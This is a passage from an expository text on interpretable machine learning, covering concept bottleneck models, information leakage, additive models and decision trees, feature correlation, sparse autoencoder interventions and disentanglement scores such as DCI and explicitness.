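| CHiQPM | 5 | 85.3% | 75.3% |

When each class uses only five features, retraining the encoder recovers most of the lost accuracy. But it may also leave more of the computation inside the encoder, where nobody can trace it. Norrenbrock and colleagues think some features probably still respond to several unrelated things, though they found this hard to measure.

CHiQPM can also give a less specific answer when an image is unclear. In the model, a Bronzed Cowbird differs from a Shiny Cowbird by one feature, a red eye. If the eye is hard to see, the model can return a group of black birds that share the features it did find. Its groups were larger on average than those of a standard method that doesn't explain its groups, and the gap was much wider when fewer errors were allowed. When 12% of groups could leave out the right species, CHiQPM returned 1.22 species on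 average and the standard method 1.16. When only 5% could, the averages were 9.05 and 2.41.

### Curves, trees and changing weights

A linear predictor assumes that each extra unit of a dimension has the same effect on the score. An additive model drops this assumption and uses a separate curve for each dimension:

score = b + f₁(z₁) + … + fₖ(zₖ).

The contribution of lung shape is now f₁(z₁), the height of its curve at the patient's value. If both very large and very small lungs were signs of disease, the curve could be U-shaped. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes additive models as mostly decomposable because they leave out interactions between features. The contributions still need a baseline, because raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 changes both contributions without changing any score. Researchers usually shift each curve to average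 zero across the data.

Unlike additive models, a decision tree can represent cases where the effect of one dimension depends on another. For example, it can test heart shape only in patients whose lungs look normal. The explanation for one patient is the list of tests on the path to the prediction, such as "lung shape below 0.3, then heart shape above 1.1". Following one path is much easier than understanding the whole tree, because a tree of depth 7 needs at most seven tests per patient but can contain 127 in total. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* therefore includes a method that searches for the smallest accurate tree.

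Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, compared a tree with a sparse linear classifier on exactly the same inputs. Their robot arm had to choose its next action, such as opening a door or moving an object, from concepts like "bread inside microwave". A language model that can interpret images had labelled the training pictures, so the concepts had names from the start. The linear classifier used the method of Wong and colleagues. The completion rate is the share of steps a model got right before its first mistake. These results are for models that also received the concepts from the previous step:

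| Task | Completion, linear | Completion, tree | Non-zero weights per action, linear | Average tests per decision, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away fruit and snacks | 100% | 94.9% | 15.7 | 3.2 |
| Heating bread | 79.7% | 84.6% | 19.0 | 3.8 |
| Serving cola | 87.3% | 95.1% | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Making coffee | 18.2% | 37.1% | 18.7 | 5.8 |

The tree did better on three of these tasks, and on all four when the models saw only the current step. This is fairly good evidence that the form of the predictor matters, especially because the researchers had trained the concepts partly to suit a linear classifier. The coffee result is less certain because the tree's completion rate had a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs.

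The last two columns are less fair to the linear model because they compare the tests the tree used for one decision with all the weights the linear model might use. Many concepts have values near zero in a given scene, so their contributions would be negligible. The linear model also wasn't very sparse. For heating bread, it used on average 19 of the 22 available inputs for each action. Still, the whole tree was smaller, with about 13 tests for that task against 96 non-zero weights.

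Wen and colleagues also used the tree to find out why the robot chose to open the microwave when it should have closed it. For such errors, they take the path to the correct action that shares the most initial tests with the path the robot took, and check the concept where the two separate. In this case, "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, although the bread was clearly inside. Setting the value to 1 corrected the choice. The example also shows a weakness of trees, since a difference of 0.023 in one input changed the action but would barely move the score in a linear predictor.

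Another option is to keep the weighted sum but let the weights change with the input, as in the self-explaining networks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). The output is

ŷ = w₁(x)z₁ + … + wₖ(x)zₖ,

where a second network calculates the weights. Each prediction still has contributions that a person can add up, but there is no single set of weights to describe the model in general. The weights are supposed to stay nearly constant when the concepts change slightly, since otherwise the second network could do all the work. According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, the original version lacked accuracy and didn't extend to datasets more complex than handwritten digits.

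Even stable weights may not determine which dimension a prediction should be attributed to. Suppose the correct output is z₁z₂. The network could give z₁ a weight of z₂ and z₂ a weight of zero, or the reverse. Both versions make identical predictions and have equally smooth weights, but they attribute the whole output to different dimensions. Reading the weights as an explanation also leaves out the network that produced them, which may be as hard to understand as the encoder.

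### When the weights mislead

Fixed weights can be unreliable too, if the dimensions are correlated. In ordinary linear regression, the variance of a weight's estimate is higher by a factor of

1/(1 − R²)

than it would be if the dimension were uncorrelated with the others. R² is the share of its variance that the other dimensions can predict. If lung shape and heart shape have a correlation of 0.9, and there are no other dimensions, R² is 0.81 and the factor is about 5.3. Researchers would need 5.3 times as many patients to estimate the weights as precisely. The exact factor differs in logistic regression, but the problem is the same.

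To see why, suppose that one training run gives both standardised dimensions a weight of 1.0, and another gives lung shape 1.5 and heart shape 0.5. A patient with a value of 1 on each dimension gets a score of 2.0 from both models, but the first model divides the credit equally and the second gives lung shape three quarters of it. The models give different scores to patients whose two values differ. When the dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, these score differences are usually small, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all patients. The models would be almost equally accurate, so neither split of the credit is well supported.

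Disentangling is supposed to prevent this by making the dimensions independent, but an encoder that learns from correlated factors may produce correlated dimensions. Sparsity can make the problem harder to notice. A strong penalty on absolute weights tends to keep one of two nearly interchangeable dimensions and drop the other, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. A weight of zero for heart shape therefore doesn't show that heart shape is unrelated to the disease. Similarly, a tree may test either dimension first.

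One remedy is to avoid selecting similar features. When Norrenbrock and colleagues added a penalty for this to QPM, the average similarity between each feature and its closest match fell from 33.9% to 22.7%, and accuracy on birds rose from 84.6% to 85.0%. A simple check is to refit the predictor on different samples of patients. If the credit keeps moving between lung shape and heart shape, it is safer to report their combined contribution.

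A more formal check compares each feature with a decoy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this check to 512 SAE features from a small language model, using 4,096 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar fitted a sparse logistic regression to the original features and knockoffs together, then subtracted the absolute value of each knockoff's weight from that of its original.

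A useless feature is as likely to score below its decoy as above it, so the number of features scoring clearly below their decoys estimates how many score clearly above them by luck. The method uses this estimate to set a threshold that should keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level, here 10%. It kept 129 features.

The test can't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal. A useful feature could fail the test because its effect is weak or because other features carry the same information. The 10% figure is approximate at best, because the guarantee requires knowing how the features are distributed and Enkhbayar assumed a Gaussian distribution. That assumption fits poorly when a feature is zero for most inputs, and one of the ten strongest discoveries was active for only 5% of inputs.

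Even a precisely estimated weight only describes how the model uses a dimension, and that dimension need not cause the disease. Taeb and colleagues, for instance, assume that the disease changes the lungs. In the worked example, lowering the lung-shape value from 1.5 to 0.5 would reduce the model's predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.45, but a treatment that changed the shape of the patient's lungs by the same amount might do nothing for the disease.

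## When the explanation is faithful

If a weighted sum gives lung shape a contribution of 1.8, then the dimension called "lung shape" added 1.8 to the score. Whether that contribution reflects the actual shape of the patient's lungs depends on what the encoder put into the dimension.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) express the first of these claims precisely in *GlanceNets*. Once we know the weights and the latent values, the original image adds no information about the score, and in that sense the explanation is faithful to the scores. But this is true of every model of the form h(e(x)), including those with useless encoders.

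### Why a simple predictor proves nothing

Any black box f, such as a deep network that outputs a disease score, can formally be written as a linear model with a single term. We can build an encoder that runs f and puts the result in its first dimension, so that z₁ = f(x), then give that dimension a weight of 1 and every other dimension a weight of 0. The model's explanation for a high score is that z₁ is high, but z₁ is the score itself, so a doctor learns nothing from the explanation.

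In this version, anyone who tried to name z₁ would notice that it followed the diagnosis. A disguised version is harder to catch. Let s₁ be the patient's true lung shape, and suppose that

z₁ = s₁ + 0.01 f(x) and z₂ = s₁,

with weights of 100 and −100. Both dimensions correlate almost perfectly with lung shape, but the weighted sum is exactly f(x). For a patient with s₁ = 1.5 and f(x) = 2, the contributions are 152 and −150. Large opposite weights on two similar dimensions are therefore a warning sign. The noise in a VAE gives some protection, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension would add noise of about 14 to this score during training. An encoder trained without noise has no such protection.

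Joint training can push a model towards these encoders even if nobody intends it. The larger the task weight λ in the IBM objective, the more training rewards an encoder that computes the answer itself and encodes it in any convenient latent dimension.

The KL penalty does little to stop an encoder from putting the answer in the latent code, because the answer contains so little information. Suppose a diagnosis is yes or no, with both equally common. An encoder could output a mean of 0.9 for yes and −0.9 for no, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The sign of the sampled value would then be right about 98% of the time, for a penalty of only 0.8 nats. The task loss would fall by roughly 0.6 nats, or about 30 after multiplying by a λ of 50, one of the settings in the IBM application. This encoding would therefore lower the total loss unless β was around 40 or more.

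### What has to be true of the encoder

The contributions explain the whole model only if each dimension the predictor uses depends on a single factor. Encoder B from the identifiability section breaks this condition because each of its dimensions mixes lung shape with heart shape. A mixed dimension doesn't affect the explanation if its weight is zero.

The dimension's name also has to fit that factor. If a dimension tracks only chest width but a doctor has labeled it "lung shape", its contribution belongs to a single real factor, but the explanation names the wrong one.

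A dimension must carry nothing else that helps with the task. We can write a strict version of this condition using conditional mutual information:

I(zᵢ; s₋ᵢ | sᵢ) = 0,

where sᵢ is the dimension's own factor and s₋ᵢ stands for all the others. For the lung dimension, this means that among patients with exactly the same lung shape, the value of z₁ tells us nothing about their hearts, their scanners or anything else. The comparison has to be among patients with the same lung shape because the factors themselves may be correlated. If people with abnormal lungs tend to have enlarged hearts, even a perfect measurement of lung shape gives some information about the heart.

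A dimension that depends on only one factor meets this condition automatically, but in practice people judge what a dimension depends on by its main effect and may miss a small effect from another factor. Suppose that z₁ = s₁ + 0.1s₂ + noise, where the two factors are independent with variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Heart shape (s₂) accounts for about 1% of the variance of z₁, which would be nearly invisible in a traversal. But the conditional information is ½ ln(1 + 0.1²/0.1²), or 0.35 nats, which is half the information in a balanced yes-or-no answer. Some of this leftover information may be useless for the task, so leakage refers only to the part that the predictor can use.

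These conditions must also hold for the inputs being explained. An encoder trained on adult chest X-rays will still output a lung-shape value for a child's X-ray, or for an image that isn't an X-ray, and nothing in the weighted sum will look wrong.

### How a concept score can carry the answer

Suppose a model uses one concept, "bone spurs", to decide whether a patient's arthritis is mild or severe. For patients who have spurs, the encoder outputs 0.90 if the arthritis is mild and 0.99 if it is severe. The predictor's score is 100c − 94.5, where c is the concept value, so the predicted probability of severe arthritis is 1% for the mild cases and 99% for the severe ones.

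A doctor would correctly read both 0.90 and 0.99 as "this patient has bone spurs", so the concept is perfectly accurate by the usual standard. But the explanation leaves out whatever the encoder used to tell the two groups apart. This also makes corrections dangerous, because if a doctor sees the spurs and changes 0.90 to 1, the predicted probability of severe arthritis rises from 1% to 99.6%.

Training the encoder on concept labels does little to prevent this. With the usual cross-entropy loss, predicting 0.90 instead of 0.99 for half the patients raises the concept loss by an average of 0.048 nats per patient. If the two grades are equally common, the code reduces the task loss by about 0.68 nats. The concept loss would need about 14 times the weight of the task loss for the code to stop reducing the total loss.

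Much of the experimental evidence on leakage comes from concept bottleneck models, in which each dimension is named after a human-labeled concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) compared three ways to train them. Independent training fits the predictor on the true concept labels, sequential training fits it on the outputs of an already trained encoder, and joint training fits the encoder and predictor together.

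Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested these methods on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models had to predict a standard grade of arthritis severity from ten concepts that radiologists use. The researchers then trained models that had only one of the ten concepts, and compared each with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. These are the root mean square errors, with the ten one-concept results averaged:

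| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept dimension predicted the grade much better than the true concept did, and adding the other nine reduced the error only from 0.47 to 0.42. Some of this advantage could be legitimate, because a continuous output can record the severity of a bone spur more finely than a label with a few levels. But that seems unlikely to explain most of it, since all ten one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, however uninformative the true concept was. Margeloiu and colleagues gave the concept loss and the task loss equal weight in this experiment, whereas the concept loss had a weight of only 0.01 in their model for identifying birds.

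Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird model and found that the "wing pattern" dimension responded to the whole bird. The same happened with independent training, so the task loss wasn't the cause. The labels may explain it, because every bird of a species received the same concept labels. An encoder could therefore recognise the species from its head and infer the wing pattern. This is weaker evidence than the knee results, because they suspect that saliency methods may be unsuited to the purpose.

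Some researchers have concluded that independent training might be the only method that makes concept bottlenecks work as intended. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that an encoder's outputs can carry extra information even if the encoder never sees the task. They trained an encoder to say whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both questions was therefore always no, which can't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. But a second network trained on the encoder's two probabilities distinguished them with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

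This works because the probability depends on how far an image is from the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4". An image of a 9 may look more like a 4 than an image of a 0 does, so the two images get different probabilities even if both probabilities are tiny. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the two outputs had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction of variation among the images. That direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts, which they defined by random boundaries in the space of images, also leaked. Their predictor was a second network, which is harder to interpret than a weighted sum, but Marconato and colleagues later found leakage in a similar experiment with a linear classifier.

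Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows leakage changing an explanation. Three independent numbers generated each input, and the correct answer was yes if at least two were positive. One jointly trained model had dimensions for only the first two concepts, "x is positive" and "y is positive". Knowing both concepts exactly gives an AUROC of 0.875, because the answer is certain when they agree and equally likely to be yes or no when they don't. The model reached 0.999, so its dimensions must also have carried information about the third number. Each of the two predicted that number's sign with an AUROC of about 0.75. The researchers also found that predictors trained on such mixed dimensions made x look more important than it was in the true rule.

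### Attempts to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no. Both 0.90 and 0.99 then become yes, which removes the code in the bone-spur example. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of rounded concepts can carry more information about the data than we might expect. Their test again used random, meaningless concepts.

When concepts have correct labels, we can bound how much information their rounded values leak. A rounded concept that is always right carries only the concept itself, so any leak has to go through its errors. If a concept is right 95% of the time, its errors can carry at most 0.29 bits. The bird model has 112 concepts, so at that accuracy their errors could together carry up to 32 bits, and picking out one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits. Joint training encourages the encoder to arrange its errors so that they identify the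 species, while independent training does little to encourage this. Rounding also suits the two-part design badly, because it would reduce a continuous factor such as lung shape to "normal" or "abnormal".

Another reply is that models leak because their concepts leave out something the task needs. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an insufficient set of concepts as one reason why training the predictor on predicted probabilities improves accuracy but corrupts the concepts. A model can have a side channel of extra, unnamed dimensions for the missing information. An accurate but disappointing explanation might then be that lung shape contributed 0.3 and unnamed information contributed 2.1.

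Adding a side channel doesn't guarantee that the missing information will go through it. Mahinpei and colleagues gave their three-number model a spare dimension for the missing concept. That dimension had an average AUROC of 0.4 for the concept, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs, and sometimes carried information about the other two concepts. They also tested concept whitening, a method that makes the dimensions uncorrelated, and could still predict every concept from every dimension. Uncorrelated dimensions can still depend on each other, and the predictor used more detailed representations than the single values researchers usually check.

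Other researchers try to remove the extra information directly. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that training a dimension to predict a concept doesn't limit what else it encodes. They add a penalty that pushes each dimension to keep only information relevant to its concept, which is close to the conditional-information condition above. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues instead obtain their probabilities by Monte Carlo dropout, running the encoder repeatedly with random units switched off. They report that these probabilities contain no leaked information.

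### Measuring leakage

We can test for this conditional information by training two classifiers to predict heart shape, one from the true lung shape alone and the other from the true lung shape and the value of the "lung shape" dimension. If the second has a lower cross-entropy loss on new patients, the dimension carries information about the heart that lung shape doesn't explain. The test requires labels for both factors, and it may miss information if a classifier is too weak.

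Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) ran into this last problem with their own information-based measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. The stability of their estimates depended on the classifier, and XGBoost, a program for training boosted trees, was the most reliable. The measure followed the expected trends when they varied the amount of leakage in synthetic data. Their evidence from less artificial settings is preliminary.

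Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, follows Makonnen, Parisini and their colleagues in separating two kinds of leakage. In inter-concept leakage, a dimension Ĉᵢ tells us more about another concept than the true concept Cᵢ does. In task leakage, it tells us more about the answer Y:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

If every patient has bone spurs and half have severe arthritis, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is 0.69 nats for the encoder that outputs 0.90 or 0.99.

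This comparison can miss leakage when the encoder also makes mistakes about the concept. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y) = I(Ĉᵢ; Y | Cᵢ) − I(Cᵢ; Y | Ĉᵢ).

The first term on the right is the useful information that the dimension has gained from elsewhere, and the second is the useful information about its own concept that it has lost. An encoder that gains 0.3 nats and loses 0.3 nats has a difference of zero, although its explanations are wrong in both respects. The first term alone is a better measure of leakage.

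### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. The better aim is "benign leakage", where the representation keeps the missing information but stores it separately from the part that a user changes when correcting a concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss, calculated with every predicted concept replaced by its true value. This trains the predictor to give good answers when a user supplies correct concepts, while still letting it use the leaked information for what the concepts don't cover.

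In one experiment, models had to identify bird species from only 22 labelled concepts. The leaky model also had 500 unnamed dimensions. The comparison model was an independently trained bottleneck:

| Measure | Leaky model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUROC for the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Correcting the leaky model's concepts raised its accuracy further. Both models had linear predictors, and on average, 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, while a leaky model without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that people who consider the independent model interpretable have no clear reason to say the leaky one isn't.

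The results are good evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts sensibly, but they don't show that those concepts explain its predictions. Five large weights can account for little of a score if hundreds of smaller ones push it in the same direction, as Wong and colleagues found with their dense layer for film reviews. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy presumably come mostly from information outside the 22 named concepts. For a bird that only the leaky model identifies correctly, a list of those concepts' contributions probably leaves out the deciding evidence.

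Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but considers them useful. That seems reasonable if the explanation includes the total contribution of the unnamed dimensions. It is much less reasonable in the bone-spur example, where a named dimension contains the extra information and the doctor can't tell how much the explanation leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that claims about leakage harming interpretability are unfalsifiable without an agreed definition of interpretability. The narrower claim that a contribution comes from the factor it is named after is falsifiable, since we can test whether the dimension contains information about anything else.

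### GlanceNets and unfamiliar inputs

Marconato and colleagues define latent dimensions as interpretable if they align with factors that the user already understands. Each dimension must depend on a single factor, so that if this factor is held fixed, the dimension doesn't change when the others do. The dimension must also rise or fall steadily with the factor. For example, z₁ = s₁² depends only on lung shape, but it has the same value for unusually small and unusually large lungs, so a doctor who took it for lung size would misread it.

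The GlanceNet is a VAE with a linear classifier. It uses labels for the factors to align some of its latent dimensions with them, and the classifier takes only those dimensions as input. The other dimensions help reconstruct the image but don't affect the prediction. Each class has its own Gaussian prior, and the centre of that Gaussian serves as the class's prototype.

They attribute leakage to a change in the data. Suppose some factors vary in the training images while others stay fixed, and the two groups are related. The encoder learns dimensions for the factors that vary. When the fixed factors start to vary in new images, those dimensions also respond to them, because the encoder never learned to ignore them. More labels for the original factors can't help, since the training images contain no examples of the new variation.

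A GlanceNet therefore tries to reject unfamiliar images. It rejects an image if the image's latent values are too far from every class prototype or if the decoder reconstructs it too poorly. Marconato and colleagues set the limits so that 95% of the training images pass.

They tested this with encoders trained only on 4s and 5s. A linear classifier then had to use the two concept dimensions to separate odd from even among the other eight digits. They measured leakage as twice the difference between the accuracy and 50%, so a score of 28% means an accuracy of 64%. In a second test, the training images were simple shapes that stayed in nearly the same place, and the new task depended on position:

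| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | About 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | About 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | About 2% | Negligible |

Rejection accounts for the whole improvement. Without it, the GlanceNet leaked no less than the ordinary bottleneck, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge. With it, the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits, and the researchers gave each of these a random label, which guarantees 50% accuracy on those images. If the remaining 15% leaked as much as they did without rejection, total leakage would be 4.5%, not far from the measured 2%.

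A model should still decline to explain kinds of images its encoder has never seen, and few of the other remedies address this problem. But the GlanceNet account covers leakage only on unfamiliar inputs. The bone-spur code works on ordinary patients from the training hospital, who are not the unfamiliar inputs a GlanceNet is designed to reject. At a 95% limit, a GlanceNet would also reject about one in twenty ordinary patients.

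### Factors that occur together

Correlated factors can break the conditions even when every input is familiar. Suppose that lung shape and heart shape each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Several of the training penalties would favour the following mixtures over the truth, because the mixtures are uncorrelated and have variance 1:

z₁ = 0.51(s₁ + s₂) and z₂ = 2.24(s₁ − s₂).

The first dimension, z₁, describes how abnormal the heart and lungs are together, and the second describes how much they differ. In most patients the heart and lungs are about equally abnormal, so a doctor who called z₁ "lung shape" would see few cases that contradicted the name. The name would be wrong for a patient with a very abnormal heart and normal lungs, who may be the kind of patient who needs an explanation.

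In 2021, Träuble and colleagues trained several thousand encoders on images with artificially correlated factors. The encoders learned the correlations, and their latent dimensions mixed those factors. The researchers could correct a trained encoder with a small number of labels.

The example above shows why a few labels can be enough. The encoder hasn't lost any information, and the true factors are weighted sums of its dimensions: s₁ = 0.97z₁ + 0.22z₂ and s₂ = 0.97z₁ − 0.22z₂. We could estimate the four coefficients by linear regression after measuring both factors in a modest number of patients. The sample would have to include patients whose hearts and lungs differ, because the others provide almost no information about the coefficients of z₂. The corrected dimensions would again have a correlation of 0.9, so the weights of a predictor using them would be harder to estimate.

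Correlation between concepts harms some encoders more than others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often positive sentiment occurred in sentences about science. They then trained several kinds of SAE and linear probes on the activations of two language models. The probes, which learn from concept labels, matched the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that. An SAE trained on the differences between pairs of sentences performed consistently at every correlation, but the probes still matched the concepts better up to about 0.9.

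### Testing by intervention

Researchers can test what a dimension depends on by changing one factor in the input, encoding the input again and seeing which dimensions change. This is more direct than looking at correlations in a dataset, which can't fully settle the question. For synthetic images, a program can draw the same scene with one property changed. For X-rays, researchers could paste the word "portable" onto an image, or scan the same patient on two machines. If the contribution of the "lung shape" dimension changes, the dimension has failed the test, because the patient's lungs are the same.

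Each change should be multiplied by the dimension's weight. In the bone-spur example, changing the severity of the arthritis without changing the spurs moves the concept value only from 0.90 to 0.99, but with a weight of 100 this adds 9 to the score and reverses the diagnosis. In the identifiability section, raising lung shape by 1 changes the two contributions by 2 and 0 for encoder A, and by 1 each for encoder B. The two models give the same total, but the separate contributions reveal the mixture in encoder B.

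The other half of the test is to change one latent dimension and check the prediction. With a linear predictor, raising a dimension by 1 always changes the score by that dimension's weight, so this confirms only that the sum is correct. The result is more informative if we decode the changed values into an image and encode that image again. Only the chosen dimension should differ, and the score should have changed by the expected amount. This check could still miss a trace that the decoder ignores, so it can't replace changing the input.

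With concept labels, researchers can instead replace a predicted value with the true one and see whether the final answers improve. Leaky models can pass this test. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model did, and so did an ordinary deep network trained without any concept loss. The ordinary network was trained with an extra task loss, calculated with 22 of its units set to the true concept values, so it learned to respond to such changes. Before any correction, those units predicted their concepts with an average AUROC of only 0.81. Passing the test therefore shows that a model makes good use of corrections, but it doesn't show what the uncorrected dimensions contain.

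Mueller and colleagues ran a large intervention test on SAE features. The features looked well separated by the usual correlational scores. Most were informative about only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features. The researchers then set the feature that correlated best with each concept to five times its highest normal value. They passed the changed activations through the rest of the language model and used probes on its last layer to measure the effect on every concept.

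Changing the feature for one concept often affected other concepts too. Selectivity is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the values of all the other concepts. For Gemma-2-2B, the larger of the two language models tested, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.67, depending on the type of SAE and the correlation in the training data. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one, but they are spread over seven to nine values, so each is on average about half as large as the intended effect.

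Interference between features was one possible explanation, so Mueller and colleagues also changed two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Each feature seems to influence several concepts by itself, which a test that only looked for interactions between features would not detect.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to control a language model by changing a single feature. They matter less for a linear classifier that reads the features, because its calculation doesn't go through the rest of the language model. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier work by Arad and colleagues, who found that the features that detect a concept in a text are mostly different from the ones that control it in the model's output. For such a classifier, changing the text itself is more useful. For example,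 rewriting a sentence in a different tense should leave the features for sentiment and subject area unchanged.

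## Tests on data whose factors are known

Nobody can look up the true lung shape behind a chest X-ray, so it is hard to check whether a latent dimension named "lung shape" matches it. Checking is much easier when a program drew the images, because the program's settings are the true factors. The dSprites dataset, for example, contains one generated image for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position, and researchers can compare an encoder's latent dimensions with those settings.

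Shapes3D works the same way, with coloured objects in coloured rooms. MPI3D includes about a million real photographs of a robot arm holding an object. Seven controlled factors vary across the photographs: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera's height, the background colour and two angles of the arm.

These datasets are easier than hospital data. Every combination of factors occurs equally often, so the factors are independent, and a short list of them accounts for nearly all the variation in the data. A method that works on these datasets might still fail on hospital data, though it probably won't work on X-rays if it fails here.

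### Scoring a latent space

Researchers used to judge disentanglement mostly by looking at pictures. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (together called DCI). To calculate them, we train a separate model, called a probe, to predict each true factor from the latent dimensions, and record how much each probe relies on each dimension. With a linear probe, this importance is the absolute value of the dimension's weight. With a random forest, it is how much splitting on that dimension improves the predictions.

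The result is a matrix R, where Rᵢⱼ is dimension i's share of the importance in predicting factor j, so each column adds up to 1. Here is an invented matrix for three dimensions and two factors:

| Dimension | Lung shape | Heart shape | Disentanglement | Share of all importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

A dimension's disentanglement score depends on its row. We rescale the row to add up to 1 and calculate

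Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the rescaled row and H is its entropy, a measure of how evenly the importance is spread. With logarithms to the base of the number of factors, H is 0 if all the importance is on one factor and 1 if every factor has an equal share. The row for z₂ becomes 1/6 and 5/6, which has an entropy of 0.65, so its score is 0.35. The overall score weights each dimension by its share of all the importance, which gives 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.80.

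Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of dimensions as the base of the logarithm. Lung shape scores 0.70 because z₁ has most of the importance, while heart shape scores 0.37 because z₂ and z₃ share it equally. The average is 0.54. A doctor would find the effect of heart shape split between two contributions, one of which also includes a little lung shape. Informativeness measures how accurately the probes predict the factors, whichever dimensions they use.

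Encoder B mixes lung and heart shape equally, so every entry in the matrix is 0.5. Disentanglement and completeness are therefore both 0, although a linear probe can predict both factors perfectly. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) proved in *DCI-ES* that if all three scores are 1 with a linear probe, and there are as many dimensions as factors, the dimensions are the true factors up to order and sign.

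Scores for individual dimensions can be misleading, because the matrix records how much a dimension helps to predict each factor, not which factors it contains. Suppose that z₁ = s₁ + 0.1s₂ and z₂ = s₂, where s₁ is lung shape and s₂ is heart shape. A linear probe recovers lung shape as z₁ − 0.1z₂, so z₂ gets about 9% of the importance for lung shape. This lowers the disentanglement score of z₂ to 0.59, although it measures only heart shape. Meanwhile, z₁ contains both factors but scores 1, the maximum. The overall score of 0.77 correctly indicates some mixing, but the individual scores wrongly attribute it to z₂ instead of z₁.

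### Measuring whether a simple predictor is enough

None of the three scores says how complicated a predictor has to be to use the latent space. Eastwood and colleagues added a fourth, explicitness, to measure this. They train a series of probes with increasing capacity, for example forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plot the prediction error against the capacity. If the error is already at its lowest with the smallest probe, explicitness is 1. The formula is

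E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where A is the area between the error curve and its own lowest point, κ₁ and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the error from guessing and ℓ* is the best possible error.

Suppose the capacities run from 1 to 5, guessing has an error of 1 and the best possible error is 0. The denominator is then 2. If one encoder's errors are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the area is 0.2 and explicitness is 0.9. If a second encoder's errors are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the area is 1.6 and explicitness is 0.2. Both latent spaces contain all the information about the factor, but only the first suits a small predictor.

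For the two-part design, explicitness shows whether a low-complexity predictor is enough, because a value near 1 means that a larger predictor would gain almost nothing. Even then, the small predictor may still be inaccurate. When Eastwood and colleagues added noise to the true factors of MPI3D, explicitness was 0.99 but informativeness was only 0.89, because no probe of any size could remove the noise.

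These are some of their results on the MPI3D photographs, using neural networks of different sizes as probes:

| Latent space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Pretrained image network | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

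The β-VAE had three times the VAE's disentanglement but almost the same explicitness. The extra penalty made the dimensions less mixed but hardly reduced the need for a complicated predictor. The linearly mixed factors had low disentanglement but high explicitness. Like encoder B, they are ideal for a linear predictor's accuracy but make its predictions very hard to explain. Their explicitness fell to 0.72 with random forests as probes, because trees need many tests to undo a mixture.

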